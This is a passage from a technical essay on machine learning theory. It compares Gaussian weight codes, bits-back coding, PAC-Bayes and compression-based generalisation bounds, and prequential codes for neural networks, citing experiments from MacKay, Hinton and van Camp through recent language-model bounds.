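s² = (squared norm)/γ.

Dividing by d, the total number of weights, caused the runaway shrinkage in MacKay's example of the measured and unmeasured objects. Dividing by γ instead counts each measured object as 0.89 of a weight and each unmeasured object as zero, so s is about 2.8 whether or not the unmeasured objects are included.

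Bits-back coding leads to the same rule. For given posteriors, the description is shortest when s² equals the average of m² + v² over all the weights. A weight that the data don't constrain has m = 0 and v = s, so it adds s² to the sum and doesn't pull the average down. The earlier formula for the fitted width was wrong because it left out v².

MacKay admits he was at first unhappy with this procedure because it seemed to choose the prior after seeing the data. He answers that the real prior is the whole collection of Gaussians of different widths. One should average over them, but using only the most probable width is a good approximation if the evidence has a single strong peak.

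MacKay tested the method by fitting a curve made of 60 overlapping bumps to noisy points, with a squared-norm penalty. Using the evidence, he estimated the penalty coefficient, 1/s², at 2.5, with an error bar from 1.3 to 5.0. He also looked for the coefficient that gave the lowest error on each of two test sets. The coefficients they gave were more widely scattered, although both sets were more than twice as large as the data he had fitted. His companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), reports a good correlation between evidence and performance on new data for networks well matched to the problem. Thodberg's *Bayesian Backprop in Action* applied the framework to spectroscopy at the Danish Meat Research Institute and also found that the networks with the highest evidence generalised well.

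### The peptide experiment

Hinton and van Camp tested their method on one task, predicting how effective a peptide molecule is from 128 numbers that describe it. They deliberately trained on only 105 molecules and kept 420 for testing. The network had four hidden units and 521 weights, nearly five for every training example.

The coding prior was a mixture of five Gaussians, whose means, variances and proportions adapted during training along with the posteriors. Unlike a single zero-centred Gaussian, a mixture can give short codes to weights that gather around several values. In the run shown, the weights formed three fairly sharp clusters.

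They measured performance by relative error, the squared error on the test molecules divided by the error from always guessing the mean of the correct answers. They ran the method five times from different starting points and picked the run with the shortest description.

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Network without a penalty | 0.967 |
| Network with weight decay, coefficient chosen on part of the training set | 0.317 |
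| Network with weight decay, coefficient chosen on the test set | 0.291 |
| Linear regression without a penalty | 35.6 |
| Linear regression with a squared penalty, coefficient chosen on the test set | 0.291 |
| Noisy weights with the mixture prior | 0.286 |

Any sensible penalty helped a great deal here, but noisy weights were only slightly better than weight decay. Hinton and van Camp call their results preliminary and say that choosing the coefficient on the test set is cheating. Still, those two rows show that a better coefficient alone would have closed most of the gap between 0.317 and 0.286. The new method's practical benefit may have been that it didn't require choosing a coefficient. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the mixture prior.

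### A shortest description that predicts nothing

Of the five runs, the network with a relative error of 0.286 had the shortest description, but Hinton and van Camp also found a network with an even shorter one. All its weights were equal and negative except the output bias (a constant added to the output). It predicted roughly the mean for every molecule, so its relative error was about 1.0. They call this result "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their method of describing the weights.

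Training quickly reached this solution whenever the full cost of the weights applied from the start. To avoid it, they multiplied that cost by 0.05 at first and raised the factor to 1 in twelve stages. The good network was therefore a local minimum, and the solution they avoided was the lowest one.

A rough calculation shows why the useless solution was so attractive. Reducing the squared error on N training cases to a fraction f of its original value shortens the code for the residuals by (N/2) × ln(1/f) nats, if the sender fits the width of that code to the errors. If the good network had the same relative error on its 105 training cases as on the test data, it saved about 95 bits. Describing its 521 weights would cancel that saving at an average of 0.18 bits each. Equal weights take almost no bits to describe, because one Gaussian in the adaptive prior can match their common value and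 the width of their posteriors. The total description length left out the bits for sending that Gaussian's settings, which might have discouraged this solution.

The data clearly contained the useful pattern, since both networks and linear models found it. A code that could describe the pattern in fewer bits than the pattern saved would have ranked it above the constant prediction. This suggests that the code was at fault, as does later work on Gaussian posteriors. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) studies networks in which every weight has its own independent Gaussian posterior and the prior is a fixed, zero-centred Gaussian. It proves that, for a squared-error loss and certain smooth activation functions, the predictions of the best such posterior revert to those of the prior as the layers get wider, whatever the data.

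The proof starts by setting the posterior equal to the prior, which makes the KL divergence zero and gives the labels a fixed expected code length. The best posterior's total code length can't be longer than this, so its KL divergence has an upper bound that doesn't rise with the width of the network. In a layer of M units, that bound limits the shift in the average output to an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M. With two training points at −1 and +1, Coker and colleagues found that networks of more than 1,000 units stayed within about 0.01 of the prior's average prediction.

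The exact posterior of the same wide networks does fit the data, so the failure comes from treating the weights as independent. The theorem covers the S-shaped units that Hinton and van Camp used, but not the now common rectified linear units. Its bounds are too loose to be useful at ordinary widths, so it cannot by itself explain a collapse in a network with four hidden units.

*Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) describes a similar failure in networks of moderate size. In its most telling experiment, the data came from a network with 50 hidden units, whose weights were drawn from the same prior that the code used. Training started from those true weights, with little noise. As the noise grew towards the level that gives the shortest code, many of the hidden units still switched off, and the network underfitted. A bad starting point or a wrong prior therefore can't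 explain the failure.

### From one hidden layer to larger networks

Hinton and van Camp could calculate the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Graves generalized the method by sampling. At each step, his method draws a set of weights from the posteriors, computes the ordinary gradient for that set, and uses it to adjust the posteriors' means and variances. He tested this on TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences, using a network with 139,536 weights to transcribe speech sounds.

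| Weights | Gaussian prior | Errors per 100 sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None (no penalty) | 27.1 |
| Exact | Fixed width | 27.4 |
| Exact | Fitted mean and width | 35.1 |
| Noisy, v learned for each weight | Fitted mean and width | 23.8 |

Ordinary weight decay, in the second row, didn't help. When Graves fitted the prior to exact weights, the prior became far too narrow, as in MacKay's example of the unmeasured objects. The same fitting worked well with noisy weights, where the formula for the width includes v². Part of the improvement came from the noise itself, because a fixed amount of noise with no preference for small weights already reduced the errors to 25.4.

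Graves also points out that only the noisy networks could compress their labels. Writing exact weights to a fine grid usually takes more bits than the network saves. With learned noise, the weights took 0.53 bits each on average, and the whole message was 28.6% as long as a uniform code for the sounds. He expects a network that achieves such compression to do well on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds turn this kind of expectation into a guarantee.

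Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, improved the gradient estimates and allowed priors of any shape. Their version, Bayes by Backprop, is still in use, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, teaches it. On MNIST, they compared two priors in networks with two hidden layers of 1,200 units. A single zero-centred Gaussian gave a test error of 2.04%, worse than the 1.88% of plain SGD without any penalty. A mixture of two zero-centred Gaussians, one wide and one very narrow, gave 1.32%, about as good as the 1.36% from dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off units during training. The mixture gives a short description to a set of weights in which most are almost exactly zero and a few are large, which a single Gaussian cannot do.

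Unlike Graves, they did not fit the prior during training, because doing so made the results worse. A prior has few parameters, so it quickly adapts to the poor weights at the start of training and then keeps the weights near those values.

Blundell and colleagues' trained networks predicted better than those from plain SGD, even though their weights had a wider range and fewer were near zero. Yet when they ranked the weights by |m|/v and set the lowest 95% to zero, the test error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%. This ranking removes a large, very noisy weight before a small one that has to be precise.

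## Why should a shorter weight code mean better predictions on new data?

Learning theory shows that if the weights have a short description under a code fixed in advance, the error on new data is probably not much higher than the error on the training data.

### The Occam bound

Suppose the n training examples and all new examples are drawn independently from the same source. A network's training error is the fraction of training examples it misclassifies, and its true error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example. For a single network chosen before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result about averages) implies that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²).

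But training chooses the network after looking at the data, and among a huge number of candidates some will have a low training error by luck. We need a limit that holds for all of them at once. The trick is to allow a larger ε for networks with longer codes. For a network whose weights take L nats, set

ε = √((L + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where δ is the risk of failure we are willing to accept. Hoeffding's inequality then gives this network a failure probability of at most δ × e^(−L). The chance that any network fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, a step called the union bound. By the Kraft inequality, the terms e^(−L) add up to at most 1, so the sum is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network therefore satisfies

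true error ≤ training error + √((L + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

including the one that training selects. This is the Occam bound, which Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, count among the simplest generalisation bounds.

With L = 10,000, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.29, so a network with a training error of 2% has a true error of at most 31%. A million weights at 32 bits each take 22 million nats, for which the formula gives a gap of 13.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is useless, and researchers call it vacuous. With 60,000 examples, any code longer than about 120,000 nats gives a vacuous bound. The formula gives only an upper limit on the gap, so a network with a long code may still predict very well.

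If the training error is zero, a sharper version is available. A network with true error p classifies all n examples correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the same union bound then gives

true error ≤ 1 − exp(−(L + ln(1/δ))/n).

For L = 10,000, the bound is 15% instead of 29%. When L is much smaller than n, the bound is close to L/n, or roughly the number of nats used to encode the weights divided by the number of training examples.

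The proof fails if the code depends on the data, because each network's ε must be set before the sample is drawn. In the earlier example, the sender gives the one-bit codeword 1 to a network that has memorised its labels. If those labels are random digits, the formula would put the true error below 0.6%, when it is actually 90%. With a code fixed in advance, describing a network that has memorised 60,000 random digit labels takes at least 138,000 nats on average, because the receiver could recover the labels from the network. The Occam bound is then vacuous.

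In the example with 1,000 weights rounded to three decimals, the two networks took 8,150 and 8,691 bits. With 60,000 training examples, the gap between training error and error on new data is guaranteed to be at most 21.7 percentage points for the first network and 22.4 for the second. The network with the smaller norm has the better guarantee, but only by 0.7 points, because most of the bits in both codes are used for precision.

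### A guarantee for random weights

Bits-back coding removed most of the bits needed to specify weights precisely, and the PAC-Bayes bound makes the same reduction in a guarantee about error on new data. David McAllester introduced the bound in 1999 (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It applies to a random predictor, which draws new weights from the posterior Q for every prediction. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) derives it informally from the Occam bound: if any draw from Q will do, the description length of a network falls from −ln P(w) to the KL divergence from Q to the prior P.

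Let a be the average training error of networks drawn from Q, and b their average true error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl(a‖b) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1),

where kl(a‖b) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. A simpler but looser form is

b ≤ a + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))).

The proof replaces the union bound with an average over the prior. For one fixed network, let f be n − 1 times the coin divergence between its training error and its true error. The average of e^f over all possible training sets is at most n, so its average over both training sets and networks drawn from P is also at most n. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the average of e^f under P is below n/δ. Moving from P to Q adds at most KL(Q‖P), because the average of any function f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P)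 plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. The coin divergence between the average errors under Q is at most the average divergence under Q. P must be chosen before seeing the data, but Q can depend on the data in any way.

For Gaussians, the KL divergence is again a norm part plus a precision part. If the prior is not centred at zero, the squared distance between the posterior and prior means replaces the squared norm. With a zero-centred prior, a smaller norm gives a better guarantee if the training error and the noise in the weights stay the same.

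This example again uses 1,000 weights, with s = 0.1, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05. If the mean weights have a root mean square of 0.1 and tolerate noise of 0.05, the KL divergence is 818 nats and the gap is guaranteed to be at most 8.3 percentage points. Halving the means lowers the divergence to 443 nats and the limit on the gap to 6.2 points. But if the smaller weights tolerate noise of only 0.001, the divergence rises to 4,230 nats and the limit to 18.8 points.

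### Choosing the width of the prior afterwards

A prior fixed before the data seems to require guessing its width s. A second union bound avoids this. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, took the idea from a 2002 paper by John Langford and Rich Caruana. They let the variance s² take any of the values

0.1 × e^(−j/100), for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

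so that neighbouring values differ by about 1%. The bound for the j-th value may fail with probability 6δ/(π²j²). Since the sum of 1/j² over all j is π²/6, the total risk is still δ, and the experimenter can pick the best value after training.

Choosing the width s from a list adds 2 ln j + ln(π²/6) nats to the bound, where j is the width's number on the list. For s = 0.1, j is 230 and this adds 11.4 nats, which is negligible next to a KL divergence in the thousands. In coding terms, Alice chooses the width after seeing the labels and sends Bob j.

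### Dziugaite and Roy's experiment

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed the first non-vacuous bound for a trained network with more weights than training examples. They used a simplified version of MNIST, in which the network has to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images with SGD until the training error was almost zero. Starting from those weights, they built a Gaussian posterior with a separate variance for each weight and adjusted its means and variances over 200,000 steps to minimize the bound. They also trained one network on random labels.

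| | One layer of 600 units | Two layers of 1,200 units | One layer of 600 units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Test error after SGD | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Test error with random weights | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence in nats | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| PAC-Bayes bound on the error | 16.1% | 22.3% | vacuous |

Across the six networks trained on true labels, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%, while held-out estimates for the same random networks were about 3%. A test set gives a much tighter guarantee. The network is fixed before the 10,000 held-out images are sampled, so L is zero and even Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap of only 1.2 points. The PAC-Bayes bound, however, gives a reason for the low error using only the training data and the code.

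The first network's KL divergence is 7,400 bits, or 0.016 bits per weight. Sending the 55,000 binary labels without a network would take 55,000 bits. For the network trained on random labels, the optimised Gaussian code takes about 290,000 bits, roughly five times as many as the labels. The code length therefore distinguishes the network that learned from the one that memorised, although both have almost the same number of weights.

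When the training error is near zero, the bound is approximately the training error plus the KL divergence per example. Dziugaite and Roy describe this as essentially the objective that Hinton and van Camp minimised in 1993.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about small weights. The guarantee covers the random networks found by optimising the bound, not the networks that SGD produced, although the SGD networks trained on real labels lay well within the posterior. The prior was also centred on the random initial weights, because a mean of zero gave much worse bounds. The guarantee therefore depends on how far the weights moved from their initial values rather than on their norm.

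### Bounds based on norms alone

Theorists had linked small weights to generalisation long before this. In a 1998 paper, Peter Bartlett proved bounds on the generalisation error of networks of sigmoid units. The bounds depend on the size of the weights and the number of layers, but not on the number of weights. The paper's title includes the conclusion that "the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network".

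Dziugaite and Roy tested a later bound of this type on a network with 600 hidden units. The bound uses the path norm. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, this is the product of the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to the output, summed over all paths. In ordinary training, the path norm grew so fast that the bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass over the data, before the training error fell much below chance. Penalising the path norm kept the bound below 1 only when the penalty was strong enough to hold the training error at 20% to 30%, and even then the bound was no better than the 50% error of guessing. They also briefly tried penalising the absolute and squared weights, with similar results.

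Another family of bounds uses the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, restate a well-known example from 2018 by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues. For a network of k layers with at most h units each and inputs of length at most B, the gap is, up to a constant and a small extra term, at most

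√(B² k² h ln(kh) × Φ / (γ²n)).

The training error counts an example as correct only if the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by more than the margin γ. The complexity Φ is the product of all the layers' squared spectral norms, multiplied by the sum over layers of each layer's squared norm divided by its squared spectral norm.

The squared norm comes from a zero-centred Gaussian prior. The proof adds Gaussian noise to the weights, with a standard deviation σ small enough that the outputs will probably move by less than γ/4. The prior has the same width as the noise, so the precision part of the KL divergence is zero and only the squared norm divided by 2σ² remains. The product appears because later layers amplify the noise in earlier ones. If they stretch their inputs more, σ has to be smaller, so the same squared norm adds more nats to the KL divergence.

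This product can be very large. For five layers, it is 1,024 if each has a spectral norm of 2, and 59,049 if each has a spectral norm of 3. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) reports that norm and margin bounds for practical networks were vacuous by orders of magnitude.

Yi and colleagues attribute part of the looseness to using the same amount of noise for every weight. Their framework lets the noise vary between weights and chooses its covariance to minimise the KL divergence while keeping the outputs within the margin. A "sensitivity matrix" describes how strongly noise in different weights affects the outputs, and can reflect the structure of a convolutional or residual network. They recover several earlier bounds as special cases and obtain others that are comparable or tighter. Hinton and van Camp had already given each weight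 its own noise level, though not to prove a theorem.

### Turning a norm limit into a number of bits

Daniely and Granot (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, connect norms to code lengths without a Gaussian prior. They count the bits needed to describe a function approximately, using a random description whose output is correct on average and has limited variance.

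To send a single weight matrix, Alice picks one entry at random. Half of the probability is proportional to the squared entry and the other half is spread evenly, so she is more likely to pick large entries. She divides the entry by its probability, rounds the result randomly to one of the two nearest integers so that the average stays correct, and sends the position and the integer. Bob gets a matrix with a single non-zero entry, which is a very poor copy, but the average of many such copies is a good one.

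Daniely and Granot prove that 2M² + ¼ copies, rounded up, are enough to keep the standard deviation of the outputs at or below 1 in every direction, for inputs of length up to 1. Here M² is the squared norm of the matrix. Each copy takes 2 log₂(2D(M + 1)) bits, with the logarithm rounded up, where D is the number of entries in the matrix. A matrix with a million entries and a squared norm of 100 takes 201 copies of 50 bits, or 10,050 bits in total. If the squared norm is 25, it takes 51 copies of 48 bits, or 2,448 bits.

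The squared norm accounts for almost all of the code length here, whereas under the fixed-grid Gaussian code it added only a little to a large fixed length. The number of weights enters only through a logarithm. However, more accurate outputs require a much longer code. Reducing their standard deviation to 0.1 takes 100 times as many copies, or about a million bits for the first matrix.

Daniely and Granot compose such descriptions layer by layer to obtain a bound for whole networks with smooth activation functions, a fixed number of layers and bounded spectral norms. If every layer has at most d units and a squared norm of at most R², the number of examples needed to keep the gap below ε is about dR²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier result was d²R²/ε². They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, but for rectified linear units rather than smooth activation functions.

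Even this bound explains little if we measure the norm from zero. Standard random initial weights have a variance of about 1/d, so each layer has a squared norm of about d before training begins. The bound then requires about d²/ε² examples, which is no better than a bound based on counting the weights, since a layer has roughly d² of them. The theorem also holds if we replace the norm with the distance from the initial weights, which is often much smaller. With d = 1,000, dR² is a million for a squared norm of 1,000 and only 10,000 for a squared distance of 10.

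### Norms that grow with the training set

More training data usually improves a network's predictions, so a bound that explains generalisation should fall as n rises. But in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found that norms grow with the size of the training set, even when the labels contain no errors, and can grow enough to make norm-based bounds rise. The spectral bound rises whenever quadrupling n more than quadruples Φ/γ².

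Alice's description of the weights can get longer as she sends more labels, because its length is spread over all of them. The guarantee still improves as long as the code length grows more slowly than n, the number of labels. Nagarajan and Kolter present evidence that norm-based measures of complexity often grow too fast to meet this condition.

Nagarajan and Kolter also criticise uniform convergence itself, which means showing that the training error is close to the true error for a whole set of networks at once, as the Occam bound does with its union over all codewords. They argue that for some problems this method fails even when the set is restricted to networks that training would actually produce on the task. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), concludes that such bounds may give partial intuition but fail to fully explain how deep networks generalise.

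One reply is to keep the bound but replace the norm with a better measure of description length, as bounds based on actual compression do. The newest of these for language models improve as the model and its training set grow together. This shows that a code-length bound need not get worse with more data, though it doesn't refute the theoretical counterexamples.

### Bounds from compressed networks

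Engineers can often shrink a trained network to a small file without much loss of accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues use the size of that file as the code length in the bound. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights, on all ten digits of MNIST, deleted all but 1.5% of the weights, and rounded the rest to 16 shared values. The compressed network took 8.1 kilobytes. Because it also tolerated Gaussian noise in the remaining weights, they could subtract another 1.9 kilobytes using a bits-back argument, leaving 6.2 kilobytes, or about 51,000 bits. The resulting bound on the error was 46%.

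They then obtained the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They compressed MobileNet, a compact network, to an effective size of 350 kilobytes, which guaranteed an error of at most 96.5%. That bound is very weak, but it is better than the 99.9% error of random guessing. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a sharp bound would require a network of about 30 kilobytes.

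They also prove that a training method that overfits heavily must produce networks with a high average code length, because one can tell from such a network which examples it was trained on. In an experiment, they trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with varying proportions of random labels and then deleted weights. Deleting half the weights barely reduced training accuracy, even when every label was random. Beyond that point, accuracy fell faster the more random labels the network had memorised.

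Lotfi and colleagues compress further by training only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random matrix converts into changes to all the random initial weights. They then round those numbers to a few learned values and encode them with arithmetic coding.

| Upper bound on the error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 46% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 11.6% | 58.2% | 93.5% |
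| Lotfi and colleagues, prior fitted to part of the data | 1.4% | 16.6% | 40.9% |

The bound in the last row looks best, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that it explains the least. Its prior is trained on one part of the data, and the bound uses only the rest. They found that testing the prior's own network on the rest gives a bound about as good. This amounts to measuring error on a validation set, which doesn't explain why the network learned anything useful from the first part. The second row uses a code fixed in advance, and its bound also depends on structure in the data. Shuffling the pixels of the CIFAR-10 images made the networks harder to compress and the bound worse.

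Such a bound applies to the compressed network and may not hold for the original, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out. The best guarantees are also still much weaker than estimates from held-out data, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026).

### Language models

Two further problems with text are that successive tokens are not independent and that the loss on a token has no upper limit. For their first language-model bounds, from 2024, Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as the independent examples. They used SubLoRA, which *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes as a hybrid of subspace training and LoRA, a method that trains small adjustments to a model. But modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, and Finzi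 and colleagues report that the compression needed badly degraded the models.

Finzi and colleagues count tokens instead. Their bound concerns the expected loss on each next token, given the actual text before it, so it doesn't directly cover entirely new documents. To limit the loss, they mix the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. If C is the code length in nats per training token and V is the number of possible tokens, the gap is at most about

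C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C + the loss caused by rounding the weights,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The largest term is usually C ln V, and ln V is the loss of random guessing.

They applied the bound to Pythia, a family of open language models, at checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. In their worked example, with 3 bits per weight and 50,000 possible tokens, the gap is about 1.8 nats per token. With a training loss of about 2, the guaranteed loss is 3.8, well below the 11 nats of random guessing. In the evaluation itself, they used 4 bits per weight, and the bound improved with model size.

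Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, shorten the description to about 1 bit per weight. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a stronger teacher model selects some of them. The message records only these selections, not the weights, and the receiver uses them to repeat the student's training. At 20 tokens per weight, going from 4 bits to 1 reduces the gap in the formula from about 2.1 nats per token to about 0.7, leaving aside any loss from rounding. For models with up to billions of weights, the bounds, which apply to the student and not the teacher, are tighter than those from a hypothetical 4-bit code that loses no accuracy. The code also needs fewer bits per weight as models and datasets grow together, which tightens the bounds further.

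Neither of these codes gets shorter when the weights are smaller. A 4-bit code uses 4 bits for every weight, whatever its size, and the student's code length depends only on how much its predictions differ from the teacher's during training. A network with a large norm can therefore have as good a guarantee as one with a small norm, and the tightest bounds for large models are not evidence for the Gaussian code in particular.

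## How short is the Gaussian code for real networks, and do other codes beat it?

Blier and Ollivier compared several ways of sending the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10, counting any bits needed to describe the network. A Gaussian code with noisy weights compressed the labels to a fraction of their original length. But a code that transmits no weights was about half as long as the Gaussian code on CIFAR-10 and less than a fifth as long on MNIST.

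### Six codes for the same labels

Lengths are in thousands of bits (kbits).

| Code | MNIST | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Gaussian with bits-back | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
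| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The figures marked "over" come from other researchers' networks and count only the weights, so the complete messages would be longer.

For the Gaussian code, Blier and Ollivier trained a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, as Graves had done. They used a zero-centred prior of width 0.05, which gave the shortest messages. The MNIST labels then take 0.37 bits each, compared with 3.32 without a network. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the total as 24.1 kbits, which doesn't change the ranking.)

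They also tried the Gaussian code on random labels, using a network with three hidden layers of 200 units. Ordinary SGD can memorise such labels, but minimising the description length drove the KL divergence to zero, and the message was as long as one without a network. With the true labels, about half of the message described the weights, so this code separates a real pattern from noise.

The Gaussian code is much worse at picking out good predictors. The networks with the shortest Gaussian descriptions were small, and the best of them classified only 66.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Accuracy was low partly because Blier and Ollivier tested networks with randomly drawn weights rather than the mean weights. Even so, choosing a network by this description length would have meant giving up a great deal of accuracy.

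### The prequential code

A prequential code sends the labels in blocks and uses each block to improve the predictions for the next. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed, so that both will always train exactly the same network. For MNIST, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Alice sends the first 8 labels with the uniform code, which takes 27 bits.
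2. Both train a network on those 8 examples.
3. Alice sends labels 9 to 16, coded with that network's predictions.
4. Both train again, now on 16 examples, and Alice sends labels 17 to 32.
5. They continue in this way, doubling the number of labels each time. A network trained on 32,768 examples codes the remaining 27,232 labels.

Bob never receives any weights, but once he has all the labels he can train the final network himself. The total length is the sum of the losses on each block just before the network trains on it. A training procedure that predicts well from few examples therefore gives a short code.

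The early blocks can take many bits to encode. On CIFAR-10, a large convolutional network needed about 1,000 labels before its predictions beat uniform guessing, and about 5,000 before the whole message so far was shorter than the uniform code. Alice can save bits by using a simpler model for the first blocks and telling Bob when to switch. Switching shortened the CIFAR-10 message from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits. Choosing how long to train the same network at each stage shortened it almost as much, to 34.9 kbits.

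This calculation doesn't use the squared norm, so large weights lengthen the message only if they make the next block's predictions worse. The length depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture. Blier and Ollivier got a shorter code from the same convolutional network when they trained it with randomly altered copies of the images and with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

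### Why did the Gaussian code lose?

In principle, a Gaussian prior also defines a prequential code. Alice and Bob predict each label by averaging over all possible weights, in proportion to their exact posterior probability given the earlier labels. The product of the probabilities they assign to the actual labels is MacKay's evidence, so the message takes −log₂(evidence) bits. The practical Gaussian code is longer by the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the exact one.

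A poor prior makes the evidence term large. The KL term is large if the exact posterior doesn't resemble a set of independent Gaussians, or if training fails to find the best approximation. Nobody can compute either term exactly for these networks, so we can't say exactly how much of the 22.2 kbits comes from each.

Blier and Ollivier doubt that the prior is a key factor. They tried Gaussian priors of several widths, and one whose settings adapted, and got similar results. They add that ordinary training works well with Gaussian initial weights and weight decay. But their experiments only compared Gaussians with one another. Blundell and colleagues got a much lower MNIST test error with a mixture of two Gaussians as the prior than with a single Gaussian, using the same kind of approximate posterior. So the shape of the prior can matter a good deal, at least for accuracy.

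There is also strong evidence against the approximate posterior. Coker and colleagues proved that in very wide networks the best set of independent Gaussians can be unaffected by the data, even though the exact posterior fits the data. In such a network, changing the width of the prior wouldn't help.

A third possibility is that the exact Gaussian code is itself longer than the prequential code. Averaging over a prior gives weight to a great many poor networks at the start, much as a large network wastes bits on the first blocks. For simple statistical models this hardly matters in the long run. Two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all approach a length of

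n × (remaining uncertainty per label) + (d/2) × log₂ n,

where d is the number of parameters. With a million weights and 60,000 labels, the second term would be 7.9 million bits, about 1,900 times the length of the whole prequential message for MNIST. Deep networks violate the assumptions behind the formula, so it gives no reason to expect the codes to agree.

The two codes were also tested on different networks, with small networks for the Gaussian code and deep convolutional networks with dropout for the prequential code. I think the independent posteriors explain most of the gap, but the experiment doesn't settle it.

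### How much of the message describes the network?

Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can reproduce the final network, so the prequential message must implicitly contain it. Blier and Ollivier suggested measuring the network's share of the message by taking the total length and subtracting the length of the same labels when encoded with the final network. The difference, called the regret, is the number of extra bits Alice sends because Bob doesn't have the network at the start.

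Yang and colleagues proved a version of this idea. Their coding prior is the distribution of final weights that the training procedure would produce if the inputs stayed the same and the labels were redrawn from their true distribution. If training is random, they subtract the recoverable random bits from the description length, as in bits-back coding. On average, the regret is then at least as large as the description length of the weights.

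The theorem assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could by working backwards from the weights. Yang and colleagues expect this assumption to hold when the network fits almost perfectly and many different sets of labels would lead to the same weights. It fails for networks that underfit or memorise heavily, and nobody can check it directly.

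The coding prior in the theorem is also very generous, because it assumes that the true label probabilities are known. If every image had only one possible label, redrawing the labels would not change them, so deterministic training would give the same weights and their description length would be zero. In general, the description length can't exceed the uncertainty that remains in the labels once the images are known, which is small for clear photographs. The theorem therefore accounts for only a small part of the regret on such data.

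Yang and colleagues also derive bounds on the test error, but these are vacuous. Their description of a network includes a list of which examples are in the training set and which are in the test set. That list alone takes so many bits that the bounds can't rule out a network getting every test example wrong.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained 540 residual networks (deep networks with shortcut connections between layers) on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the depth, weight decay, batch size, random seed and subset. For the networks with a training accuracy above 85%, they measured the correlation between the regret and the generalisation gap, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

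| Correlation with the generalisation gap | Gap in loss | Gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian-based estimate of the information in the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The Gaussian estimate comes from earlier work by Kawaguchi and colleagues, who fitted a Gaussian posterior to the weights to estimate how much information the weights contain about the training set. It does better when we compare only the rankings of the networks, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.31, but the regret still does better, with 0.88 on both. Yang and colleagues attribute the estimate's weaker results to the difficulty of fitting a Gaussian in so many dimensions. The estimate also doesn't measure the code length of the weights under a zero-centred prior, so its weaker results aren't direct evidence against the squared norm.

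The regret has a built-in advantage in this test because each block's loss is measured on examples that the network hasn't yet seen. In these experiments the last block held roughly an eighth of the images, and its loss minus the training loss is almost a direct measurement of the generalisation gap. We should therefore expect a high correlation, whether or not a short description of the weights causes good generalisation.

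### Is zero the right centre?

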